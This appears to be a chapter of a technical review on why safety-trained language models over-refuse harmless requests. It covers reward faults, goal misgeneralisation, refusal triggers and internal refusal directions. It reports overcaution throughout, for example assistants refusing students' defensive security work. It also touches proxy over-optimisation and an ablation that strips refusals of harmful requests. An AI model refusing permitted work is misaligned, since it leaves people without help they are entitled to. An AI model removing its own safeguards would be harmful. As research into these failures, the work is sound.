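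In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful requests, they rewarded it for giving a safe final answer and, separately, for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning. In the first version, both rewards applied to the whole response. The safety of the final answers levelled off early, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, even on ordinary requests, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. Kim and Kumar conclude that this made over-refusal worse. Testing only the final checkpoint would not have shown that the later training added almost no safety.

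Pan and colleagues compared the different kinds of reward fault under pressure. They increased the size of the policy's neural network in their simulations and recorded whether the true reward fell:

| Kind of fault | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological misspecification | 4 | 3 |
| Scope misspecification | 1 | 1 |

The evidence that misweighted rewards are safer to optimise is very thin. If four of the first eight proxies were bound to fail and the kind of fault made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this wide about half the time. Pan and colleagues also designed the proxies themselves, for small simulations that involved no language, so the counts don't show how often either fault occurs or does damage in chat assistants.

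The classification is also debatable. One of the three ontological failures was an epidemic policy whose reward left out political cost, which could equally count as misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero. Moving it would change the counts to two failures out of five for misweighting and two out of three for ontological faults.

The simulations are more useful as a guide to running the test. With the misweighted reward for the Atari game, enlarging the network did no harm, but training it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A developer who varies only one source of optimisation pressure could miss such a fault. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so widely spaced checkpoints or model sizes may give little warning. The true reward also fell in cases where it was positively correlated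 with the proxy, so a reward model that mostly agrees with human judgments can still produce a worse policy.

Model size is a poor measure of optimisation pressure in released chat assistants. In *FalseReject* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B answered 78 per cent of the harmless requests and the far larger Llama 3.1 405B answered only 56 per cent. Over-optimisation in the larger model could explain the gap, but so could differences in the two models' safety training. To test the effect of size, a developer has to train models of different sizes on the same reward.

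### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Developers often check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts labellers' choices on comparisons held back from training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* summarises a mathematical argument that a good result on such a test doesn't guarantee a policy with low regret, which is the gap between the true reward a policy earns and the best achievable.

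If the training data cover every possible response, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But the required error shrinks as the rarest responses become rarer, and for a language model it would be impossibly small. For any fixed level of error, many realistic data sets allow a reward model that stays within that error but whose optimal policy is bad. Penalising drift from the starting model doesn't solve this problem in general.

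Lukas gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The training data contain almost no answers like this, so the reward model can score them highly without much effect on its average error. A policy in training may then learn to produce them. Similarly, if refusals of harmless requests appear in one comparison in 1,000, a reward model can get every one of those comparisons wrong and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

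This worst-case result proves that such a reward model could exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

Mu and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. Their first model trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The safety comparisons made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's data, but they contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a low-ranked refusal. The data contained too little evidence that refusing could be wrong, and the reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same average score as helpful answers.

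Nearly equal averages can't by themselves explain why the model refused everything. If all refusals and all answers had scored the same, the reward wouldn't have pushed the model towards either. Some refusals probably scored higher than the answers, and training reinforced them. A developer measuring the refusal premium should therefore include refusals written by the trained policy as well as a few stock phrases.

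To repair the data, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker responses in the comparisons for each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained with the corrected data no longer refused everything. This is good evidence that the lack of refusals in those comparisons had caused the problem, because adding them changed the behaviour. It did not explain all the refusals, however, as human evaluators found that the corrected model still refused 15 per cent of harmless requests.

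### Replacing the reward

A developer can also replace the part of the reward suspected of causing over-refusal. If over-refusal then falls, the new reward works better, but the developer may still not know what was wrong with the old one, because a new reward can compensate for a fault.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI developed rule-based rewards in 2024. A language model estimates the probability that each statement on a list, such as "contains a short apology" or "refuses", is true of a response. The rule-based score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and training adds it to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank sample responses in the order set by their written rules. For a harmless request, the rules rank an answer above a refusal.

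Human evaluators compared three models without knowing which had written each response:

| Source of the safety reward | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety comparisons | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal, but the model gave more unsafe responses than the one trained on human comparisons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trading safety for less over-refusal. The evaluators were members of the research team, and they labelled only 70 of the requests as calling for a firm refusal.

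Mu and colleagues kept the faulty reward model, which was trained on human comparisons, and added rules that penalise refusals of harmless requests. The rules outweighed the reward model, and over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized policy. This improvement doesn't identify the original fault, because the rules penalise these refusals whatever their cause.

In another experiment, they kept the rules the same and changed the size of the model that graded the statements. The smallest grader was right about 44 per cent of the time and the largest about 94 per cent. As the grader grew, over-refusal fell and safety stayed roughly constant. Inaccurate grading can therefore cause over-refusal even when the written rules describe the right behaviour.

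The rules also depend on classifying the request correctly. Human labellers disagreed with an automatic system on about one in ten of the training requests it had marked for firm refusal. On those requests, the rules rewarded a firm refusal that the labellers did not consider the right response.

### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI's later method changes how the reward combines helpfulness and safety. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores:

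r = h × s

A response can earn helpfulness credit by doing what the user asked, or by declining with clear reasons and useful alternatives. A refusal without reasons or alternatives earns almost no helpfulness credit, even if it is completely safe.

In the earlier example, multiplying the scores ranks the responses correctly for both requests, with no need to choose a weight. Answering the Linux question earns 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, while a refusal with useful alternatives earns 0.4 if its helpfulness is 0.4. Helping with the fraud earns 1 × 0 = 0, so the same kind of refusal earns more there.

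It still depends on accurate scores. If the safety model gives the Linux answer 0.3 for safety because it contains the word "kill", the answer's total reward is 0.3, less than the 0.4 for the refusal with alternatives. The trained assistant would then politely redirect the user instead of flatly refusing. A grader that searches for stock phrases might record this as an improvement, although the user still hasn't learned how to stop the process.

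Yuan and colleagues compared the method with conventional refusal training in two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had another model rate the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign ones. The benign result matters more for over-refusal, because explaining the refusal of a malicious request better doesn't reduce over-refusal. However, the classifier labelled some prompts malicious that could have had a legitimate purpose, so part of the larger gain may also reflect less over-refusal.

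Human reviewers came to a similar overall conclusion on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old model's in 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of the new responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old ones.

The experiment can't show that multiplying the scores caused these gains, because the new method also changed the supervised examples, which taught the model to choose between a direct answer, limited safe help and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also updated its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy called for refusing requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new one, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier, so some refusals that were correct under the old policy would be errors. To isolate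 the effect of the reward, the developer would have to keep the policy and the supervised examples fixed and compare multiplying the two scores with taking their weighted sum.

Safe-completion training doesn't always make a model more forthcoming. OpenAI's o3, which had conventional refusal training, gave full technical details when asked how to ignite a material common in fireworks, but refused when the user asked for the same details in more suspicious wording. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the details even for the first wording and offered safety standards and other general help. The published policy restricts detailed instructions of this kind, though a professional who sets up fireworks displays might call that response over-refusal. Refusal training had made o3 sensitive to how the user phrased the request, whereas the new reward depends on what the response would enable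 someone to do.

### Rewarding reasoning and answers separately

Kim and Kumar suspected that safety-trained models often decide to refuse before considering what an ambiguous request might mean. After their first version failed, they applied each reward only to the relevant part of the response. On harmful requests, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a limit, and the final answer for being safe. On harmless requests, the reward was the average of a general helpfulness score and a judgment of whether the model had refused.

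They compared the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, with models trained from the same starting point on the same data. Each model received a combined score for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests that look dangerous:

| Training reward | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safe final answer only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |

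The combined score is a quadratic mean, which is the square root of the average of the two squared rates. It can't show how much over-refusal fell. A score of 0.930 could mean 93 per cent on both measures, or perfect safety with about 15 per cent of harmless requests refused. A model that refused everything would score 0.707, slightly more than a model that scored 70 per cent on both.

If over-refusal did fall, the comparison between the last two rows is the most useful for diagnosis. Both models learned from the same reward models and the same data, and the main difference was which words in the response each reward applied to. It would therefore be hard to attribute the improvement to what the reward models measured or how they were weighted. The improvement would suggest that some of the over-refusal arose from how the policy learned from the reward scores. However, SEAR's training also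 skipped updates from responses whose final answers gave no useful signal, which could account for some of the difference.

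## Can a correct training signal still produce over-refusal?

A policy can learn the wrong rule even when every reward it receives in training is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with simple video games. In one, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

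The agent earned reward only for reaching the coin. But "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour either rule. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation: in a new setting, the agent stays capable but acts as if it were maximising a different reward, so it earns little of the actual reward. Safety data in which "kill" appears only in harmful requests would create the same ambiguity for an assistant.

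### A wrong goal or a learned shortcut?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that also covers language models. A model meets this definition if it can do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The model doesn't need an internal representation of that goal.

In one example, researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both values before answering. When the researchers then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. All ten samples were correct, but they fitted both "ask a question first" and "ask for what you don't know".

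Over-refusal meets this definition whenever the assistant could easily have answered, but it is weak evidence of a goal. The CoinRun agent had to steer past obstacles for a whole level, whereas a refusal takes one sentence. A goal of avoiding violent topics would explain the Linux refusal, but a shortcut such as "apologise if the request contains 'kill'" explains it equally well. A goal would be more plausible if the assistant also avoided those topics in other ways, such as changing the subject or abandoning a long task halfway through. The repair is much the same in either case, because the training cases failed to rule out the wrong rule. "Misgeneralisation" here therefore means only that the policy learned the wrong rule, whether or not it has a goal.

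### Harmless phrases in harmful requests

Researchers can test whether correct examples are enough to cause over-refusal by running experiments with known training labels. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. For example, someone who asks for help making a fake testimonial video also says "can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse that request can teach it to associate these phrases with refusal too. The researchers define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training request after the signs of harmful intent are removed.

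They used GPT-4o to extract the triggers. For example, it turned a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. It then rewrote each trigger in three versions, each further from the original. The researchers gave these harmless requests to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refused very little to begin with. The table shows how many it refused before and after safety training.

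| Harmless request | Before safety training | After training on refusals only | After training with 80% of the weight on benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger as extracted | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything, so its results are weak evidence about triggers. The last column is better evidence because the model there also trained on answers to benign requests. It still refused most of the triggers, and it refused fewer as the wording moved away from the harmful originals. But it refused 45 per cent of even the loosest rewrites, so a lot of the over-refusal was probably not tied to particular phrases.

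### How refusal spreads during fine-tuning

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked how refusal spread during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. In the smallest model, they tracked the refusal probability (the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases) for three sample requests. One asked what happens when a hurricane forms, one asked how to eliminate jobs at a company, and one asked about "terminating people I don't like".

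Early in training, the model became more likely to refuse even ordinary requests. The probability of refusal rose to about 10 per cent for one such request, and Lu and colleagues also found a sharp rise across 300 others. An evaluator who always selects the most probable response would probably have missed this, because the model would still have answered.

One proposed explanation is that training a model on one request changes its response to another roughly in proportion to how similar the two requests are. Similarity is measured by comparing gradients, which show how a small change in each of the model's parameters would alter its output. Two requests are similar in this sense if the same parameter changes affect the model's output on both. In samples of 25 requests of each kind, harmful requests were very similar to harmless ones that sound harmful, and they remained so after ordinary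 fine-tuning. Training the model to refuse a harmful request therefore also made it more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound like it.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe the same effect as a pull on each borderline request. They define the refusal preference margin as

m = ln p(refusal | x) − ln p(helpful answer | x)

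where p is the probability that the policy gives to a particular response to request x. The margin is positive when the refusal is more probable than the helpful answer. It is the policy's counterpart to the refusal premium, Δ, which compares the scores that the reward gives to the two responses.

Now suppose that the model takes one small training step on harmful requests, all correctly paired with refusals. Let u be the direction in which this step moves the parameters. Let v be the direction that would make the model likelier to refuse the borderline request, and w the direction that would make it likelier to answer. For a small learning rate η, the margin changes by about

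η(u·v − u·w)

Each product measures how far two directions agree, so the margin rises if the direction for learning to refuse harmful requests agrees more with the direction for refusing the borderline request than with the one for answering it. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B. They also found that the updates from harmful requests were very similar and lay mostly along a few shared directions. Their proposition separates the agreement along those shared directions from the rest. If the shared directions favour refusal by more than the rest could offset, the step raises the margin.

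Many small training steps can make a refusal more probable than the helpful answer even when every label is correct. If the refusal starts out one-third as probable as the answer, then m, the natural log of the refusal's probability divided by the answer's, is −1.10. Fifty steps that each add 0.03 raise m to 0.40, which makes the refusal about one and a half times as probable as the answer.

The proposition covers only the effect of harmful examples on the margin. If training also includes borderline requests with helpful answers, those examples will normally bring the margin back down, and the proposition doesn't establish which effect is larger. Chen and colleagues' remedy, GOAL, removes the shared refusal directions from the updates for borderline requests and trains the model to represent harmful and borderline requests differently. On a hard set from OR-Bench, Llama 2 7B answered 77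 per cent of the harmless requests after GOAL and 66 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of data. This improvement doesn't show that the updates from harmful requests had caused the refusals, because GOAL deliberately leaves those updates unchanged.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is a better test because it reduces the similarity before safety training begins. They first trained the model to represent 250 harmless XSTest requests differently from 500 harmful requests, a stage called contrastive refinement, and then ran the same safety training as before. For comparison, they skipped this stage and instead added harmless XSTest requests, with suitable answers, to the safety training. The first three columns of figures show how many of OR-Bench's harmless requests each model answered, and the last two show how many of each model's responses to harmful requests were safe.

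| Model | Standard training | With XSTest answers added | With contrastive refinement | Safe responses, standard | Safe responses, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Over-refusal fell sharply with little loss of safety, although the examples of refusal stayed the same. This supports the view that the model extended correct refusals to harmless requests because it represented them similarly to harmful ones. However, the preliminary stage lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a set of difficult science questions from 56 to 51 per cent.

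### The same opening every time

The wording of correct refusals also matters. As reported earlier, *Refuse without Refusal* found that models refused fewer harmless requests when their safety examples gave reasons without a stock refusal. Its further experiments help explain why. They use four base models, which had no earlier instruction training, with 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples.

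One experiment replaced the stock refusal at the start of every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" Llama 3.1 8B then answered 44 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 39 per cent with the stock refusal and 71 per cent when the responses gave only reasons. The polite opening lowered the rate nearly as much as the refusal did, so learning to say "I'm sorry" can't be the only cause. It is more likely that the model learned to associate superficial features of a request with the fixed opening that marked out safety responses. The rate rose to 55 per cent when the refusal varied among 15 wordings, and to 60 per cent when the refusal came at the end of the response.

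Another experiment comes close to creating a trigger word on purpose. The researchers chose five words and trained five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing one chosen word began with a stock refusal, and the rest gave only reasons. They tested every version on 50 harmless requests for each word. The table shows the share of harmless requests each version answered.

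| Word in the harmless request | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals for the other words (average) | Stock refusals for this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Attaching the stock refusal to a word lowered the answer rate on harmless requests containing that word by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with attaching it to another word. Requests about money are an exception to the claim in *Refuse without Refusal* that performance on the other words stayed comparable. Their answer rate fell by 18 points whichever other word had the stock refusals, and by only 6 more points, or three of the 50 requests, when the word was "money". The overall pattern is still good evidence that a policy can learn a trigger word from examples that were all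 correct, because every version learned to decline the same harmful requests.

The researchers also produced the effect without training, by putting five sample exchanges in the prompt, two of them about safety. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests when the two safety samples contained only reasons, and 52 per cent when they also contained a refusal. As with Gopher's question about the number 6, a few correct examples suggested a rule that was too broad.

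### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Security work is a hard case for any assistant that has linked certain words to refusal, because defenders have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three assistants from 2024 refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2 per cent. The refusal rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

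The assistants refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained any of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of requests that contained none, so they were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a term was present. The two groups were different requests from real users, not matched pairs, although Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent. Requests with attack terms may therefore also have asked for riskier things.

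The listed terms can't explain most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2 per cent implies that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed term, and these account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. Consistent with this, the study found that a classifier using only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.572. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, so 0.5 is chance.) A classifier using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content, reached 0.827.

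Campbell's (2026) blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, attributes the refusals to "surface-level lexical cues". The paper instead concludes that they depend on similarity in meaning to harmful content. The paper's reading fits the figures better, but embeddings also reflect vocabulary, including words outside the list of 11. The result therefore rules out a short list of trigger words more clearly than sensitivity to words in general.

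The assistants refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests with phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, and 11.6 per cent of those without. When the researchers rewrote the authorised requests to remove such phrases, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often falsely claim to be authorised, so a policy could have learned to refuse requests that make this claim from correctly labelled attacks. It could equally have learned to do so from a reward model that scored those refusals too highly.

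The true refusal rates are probably lower, because the study counted any response containing a phrase such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. A helpful explanation of malware might well contain either phrase. In a sample of 200 responses, phrase matching classed 50 per cent as refusals and human reviewers classed 35 per cent. If the false positives were concentrated in answers about attacks, the ratio of 2.72 is also too high.

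Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. The competition permitted this, but the assistant had only the student's word for it.

### What the reward says about the refused requests

As with the Linux question, an assistant's sensitivity to words can't show whether it has misgeneralised or has a misaligned proxy, because a reward model can learn the same shortcut. Xue, Lu and their colleagues supplied the labels in their experiments, so we know those labels were correct, but we don't know whether the three assistants in the competition study were trained on correct labels.

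Refusals score differently under the two explanations. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores highly, while a policy that has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward that trained it. If the refusal premium is consistently negative on the requests the policy refuses, the developer should therefore suspect misgeneralisation.

The score has to be the complete reward used in training, including any rules or classifier added to the reward model. It shouldn't come from the critic, a separate network that some training algorithms use to predict future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials, away from those high-value positions. The critic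 and the policy had misgeneralised in different ways.

A refusal that scores poorly may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. Under the drift penalty, the best policy has a margin of

m = m₀ + Δ/λ

where m₀ is the starting model's margin. Suppose that Δ is −0.2 and λ is 0.1, so that reinforcement learning should lower the margin by 2. If supervised fine-tuning had left it at 3, it ends at 1 and the model still refuses, although it learned exactly what the reward and the penalty called for. If the margin instead rose from −1 to 1, the policy moved against its reward, which is much stronger evidence of misgeneralisation. The developer therefore needs the margin from before reinforcement learning as well as after it.

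The next step is to search the training data for the refused requests and others like them.

| Reward on the refused request | Similar requests in training? | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Favours refusing | Yes or no | A fault in the reward |
| Favours answering | No | Misgeneralisation |
| Favours answering | Yes | Incomplete learning, or refusals left over from an earlier stage |

Lu and colleagues' comparison models seem to belong in the last row. Adding XSTest requests and good answers to Llama 3 8B's training data raised the share of XSTest's harmless requests it answered from 79 per cent to only 84 per cent. These requests were no longer new to the model, so a lack of coverage can't explain most of the remaining refusals. The few hundred added examples may have been too few to outweigh the 1,000 refusals.

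If the reward is wrong only because the reward model extrapolated badly from correct labels, the developer should add comparisons for the refused requests, retrain the reward model, and then retrain the policy.

### Do added examples repair unseen cases?

If the training cases fit both the right rule and a wrong one, adding cases that rule out the wrong one should help with requests the policy has never seen. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, however, the agent had learned to head for the top right corner, where the reward had always been. It kept using location as a guide until training spread the reward over quite a large area.

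The results for assistants are similarly mixed. As a baseline for GOAL, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models in the ordinary way on 200 harmful requests, 200 benign ones and 100 borderline ones, all with suitable responses. They then tested the models on OKTest and CoCoNot, two sets of harmless requests that had supplied no training examples:

| Model | OKTest answered: before | After | CoCoNot answered: before | After |
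|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76% | 92% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 94% | 68% | 85% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 75% | 77% | 81% |

Scores on a standard test of resistance to harmful requests didn't fall for any of the three models. So the repair carried over to unseen requests, but Gemma answered slightly fewer of the hard OR-Bench requests than before (58 per cent, down from 62), even though the training set included some requests from the same source. The repair worked better than Lu and colleagues' additions, perhaps because one in five training examples was a borderline request, while their additions made up only about 1 per cent of their data.

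The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues compared training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions to training with 248 harmless requests built from the refusal triggers. With the ordinary instructions, their Llama model refused 57 per cent of general user requests in the Koala set and almost all of the hard OR-Bench requests. With the 248 matched requests, it refused 21 per cent of the Koala requests and 59 per cent of the hard OR-Bench requests. Attacks on this second model succeeded more often, but still less than 8 per cent of the time on the worst of three tests. When the researchers removed one detail from each matched request, refusals on Koala rose to 55 per cent.

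Xue and colleagues exaggerate when they say their method brings refusals below the original level. Before safety training, this model had refused 5 per cent of the Koala requests and 17 per cent of the OR-Bench ones. The ordinary instructions are also an unusually weak baseline, because the model trained on them refused 96 per cent of grade-school maths problems, far worse than any result Lu and colleagues got with a similar set of instructions.

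To find out how widely a fix applies, the developer should keep whole groups of requests out of training and use them for testing. If the new training examples and the test both contain "kill", success may mean only that the model has learned an exception for that word. Training on harmless requests with "kill" and testing on harmless requests with "shoot" would show whether it has learned to judge intent. The test also needs harmful requests with either word, in case the model has become less likely to refuse in general.

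Even a repair that extends to new words doesn't prove misgeneralisation, because supervised answers can also overwrite refusals caused by a faulty reward. Meta never published Llama 2's original safety data, so Chen and colleagues' results can't show which fault they repaired. A more revealing experiment adds the borderline requests to training without answers and uses the original reward to score the policy's responses. If the reward was sound and the original training merely lacked these requests, over-refusal should fall, including on the groups held back. If the reward scores refusals above answers for these requests, over-refusal should rise. The test works only if the policy already answers such requests sometimes, since otherwise there are no answers to reinforce.

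Xue and colleagues came closest to testing this when they repeated their comparison using reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Replacing ordinary benign requests with trigger-matched ones cut refusals from 67 to 18 per cent on the harmless half of JailbreakBench, and from 98 to 57 per cent on the hard OR-Bench requests. However, they describe the rules as checking only whether a response is harmful. Such a reward scores a harmless answer and a needless refusal the same, so it may not have been a correct signal for borderline requests.

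## What do the model's internal representations reveal?

The reward and the training data show what pushed the policy towards refusing. A developer with access to the model's weights can also look inside the policy to see whether it represents a refused request as harmful or harmless.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The layer's attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the result. Both add their output to the hidden state, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole request.

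To find out how a model represents harm, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through it and record the hidden states, h, at the same layer and token position. They then average each group and subtract:

v = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

The result, v, is a direction. For example, if each state had only two numbers and the groups' averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the groups.

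Finding a difference, v, between average hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers test this by adding v to the hidden states while the model runs (steering) or by removing the part of each state that lies along v (ablation). Dong and colleagues used steering to shift a model's criterion.

The direction v is also ambiguous if the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, because v could then represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

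### Harm at one position, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, resolved this ambiguity by studying cases where models refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. They recorded hidden states in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions. The first was the last token of the user's instruction. The second was the last of the markers that chat software adds after the instruction to end the user's turn and open the assistant's.

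Both positions come after the whole request, but the markers still affect refusal. When the researchers left them out, Llama 3 refused 58.9 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, down from 96.0 per cent. The other two models also refused less.

At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then gave other requests a clustering score:

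s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for answered harmless)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means the request lies closer to the harmful requests that the model refused.

The harmless requests that the models had refused came from XSTest. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". In all three models, the representations of these requests at the end of the instruction were on average closer to those of harmless requests that the models had answered. After the markers, they were closer to those of harmful requests that the models had refused, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. Harmful requests that the models had answered showed the opposite pattern. The representation at the end of the instruction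 therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the one after the markers mainly whether the model will refuse it.

Some requests did not follow the averages. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the first-position score over all layers and used it to classify each request. Among the harmless XSTest requests that each model refused, this method classified 100 per cent as harmless for Llama 2, 91.6 per cent for Qwen2 and 78.5 per cent for Llama 3. About a fifth of Llama 3's over-refusals therefore looked harmful even at the end of the instruction, so one model can have both kinds of over-refusal.

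The clustering is only a correlation, so the researchers also steered the models with a harmfulness direction, computed at the first position, and a refusal direction, computed at the second. Either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer for each, Llama 3 refused 94 per cent of them when steered with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from refusals alone what the two directions represented.

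To separate judging a request harmful from being inclined to refuse it, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to refuse. A direction that makes the model judge the request harmful should therefore change its answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave the answer as "No".

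Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm and that the refusal direction does something else.

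The experiment is weaker evidence about how ordinary refusals arise, because the researchers added the directions artificially. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction also caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction, so representing a request as harmful may not be enough to make a model refuse it.

### One refusal direction or several?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported that ablating one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They took this direction from the tokens after the instruction, which Zhao and colleagues found mainly represent refusal. The direction may therefore not represent harm, although later researchers often assumed that it did. On that assumption, a model that refused the Linux question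 would also have represented it as harmful, and every over-refusal would look like a failure to recognise a harmless request.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions from different kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, over-refusals, and replies to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly unrelated.

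Steering along any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect. The test set had 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and Gemma refused half of each before steering. Afterwards, it refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Rates this close to the maximum could hide differences between the directions, though Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals of harmful requests in the three models tested. Most of the individual directions removed far fewer. The kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a component, with other components specific to each kind.

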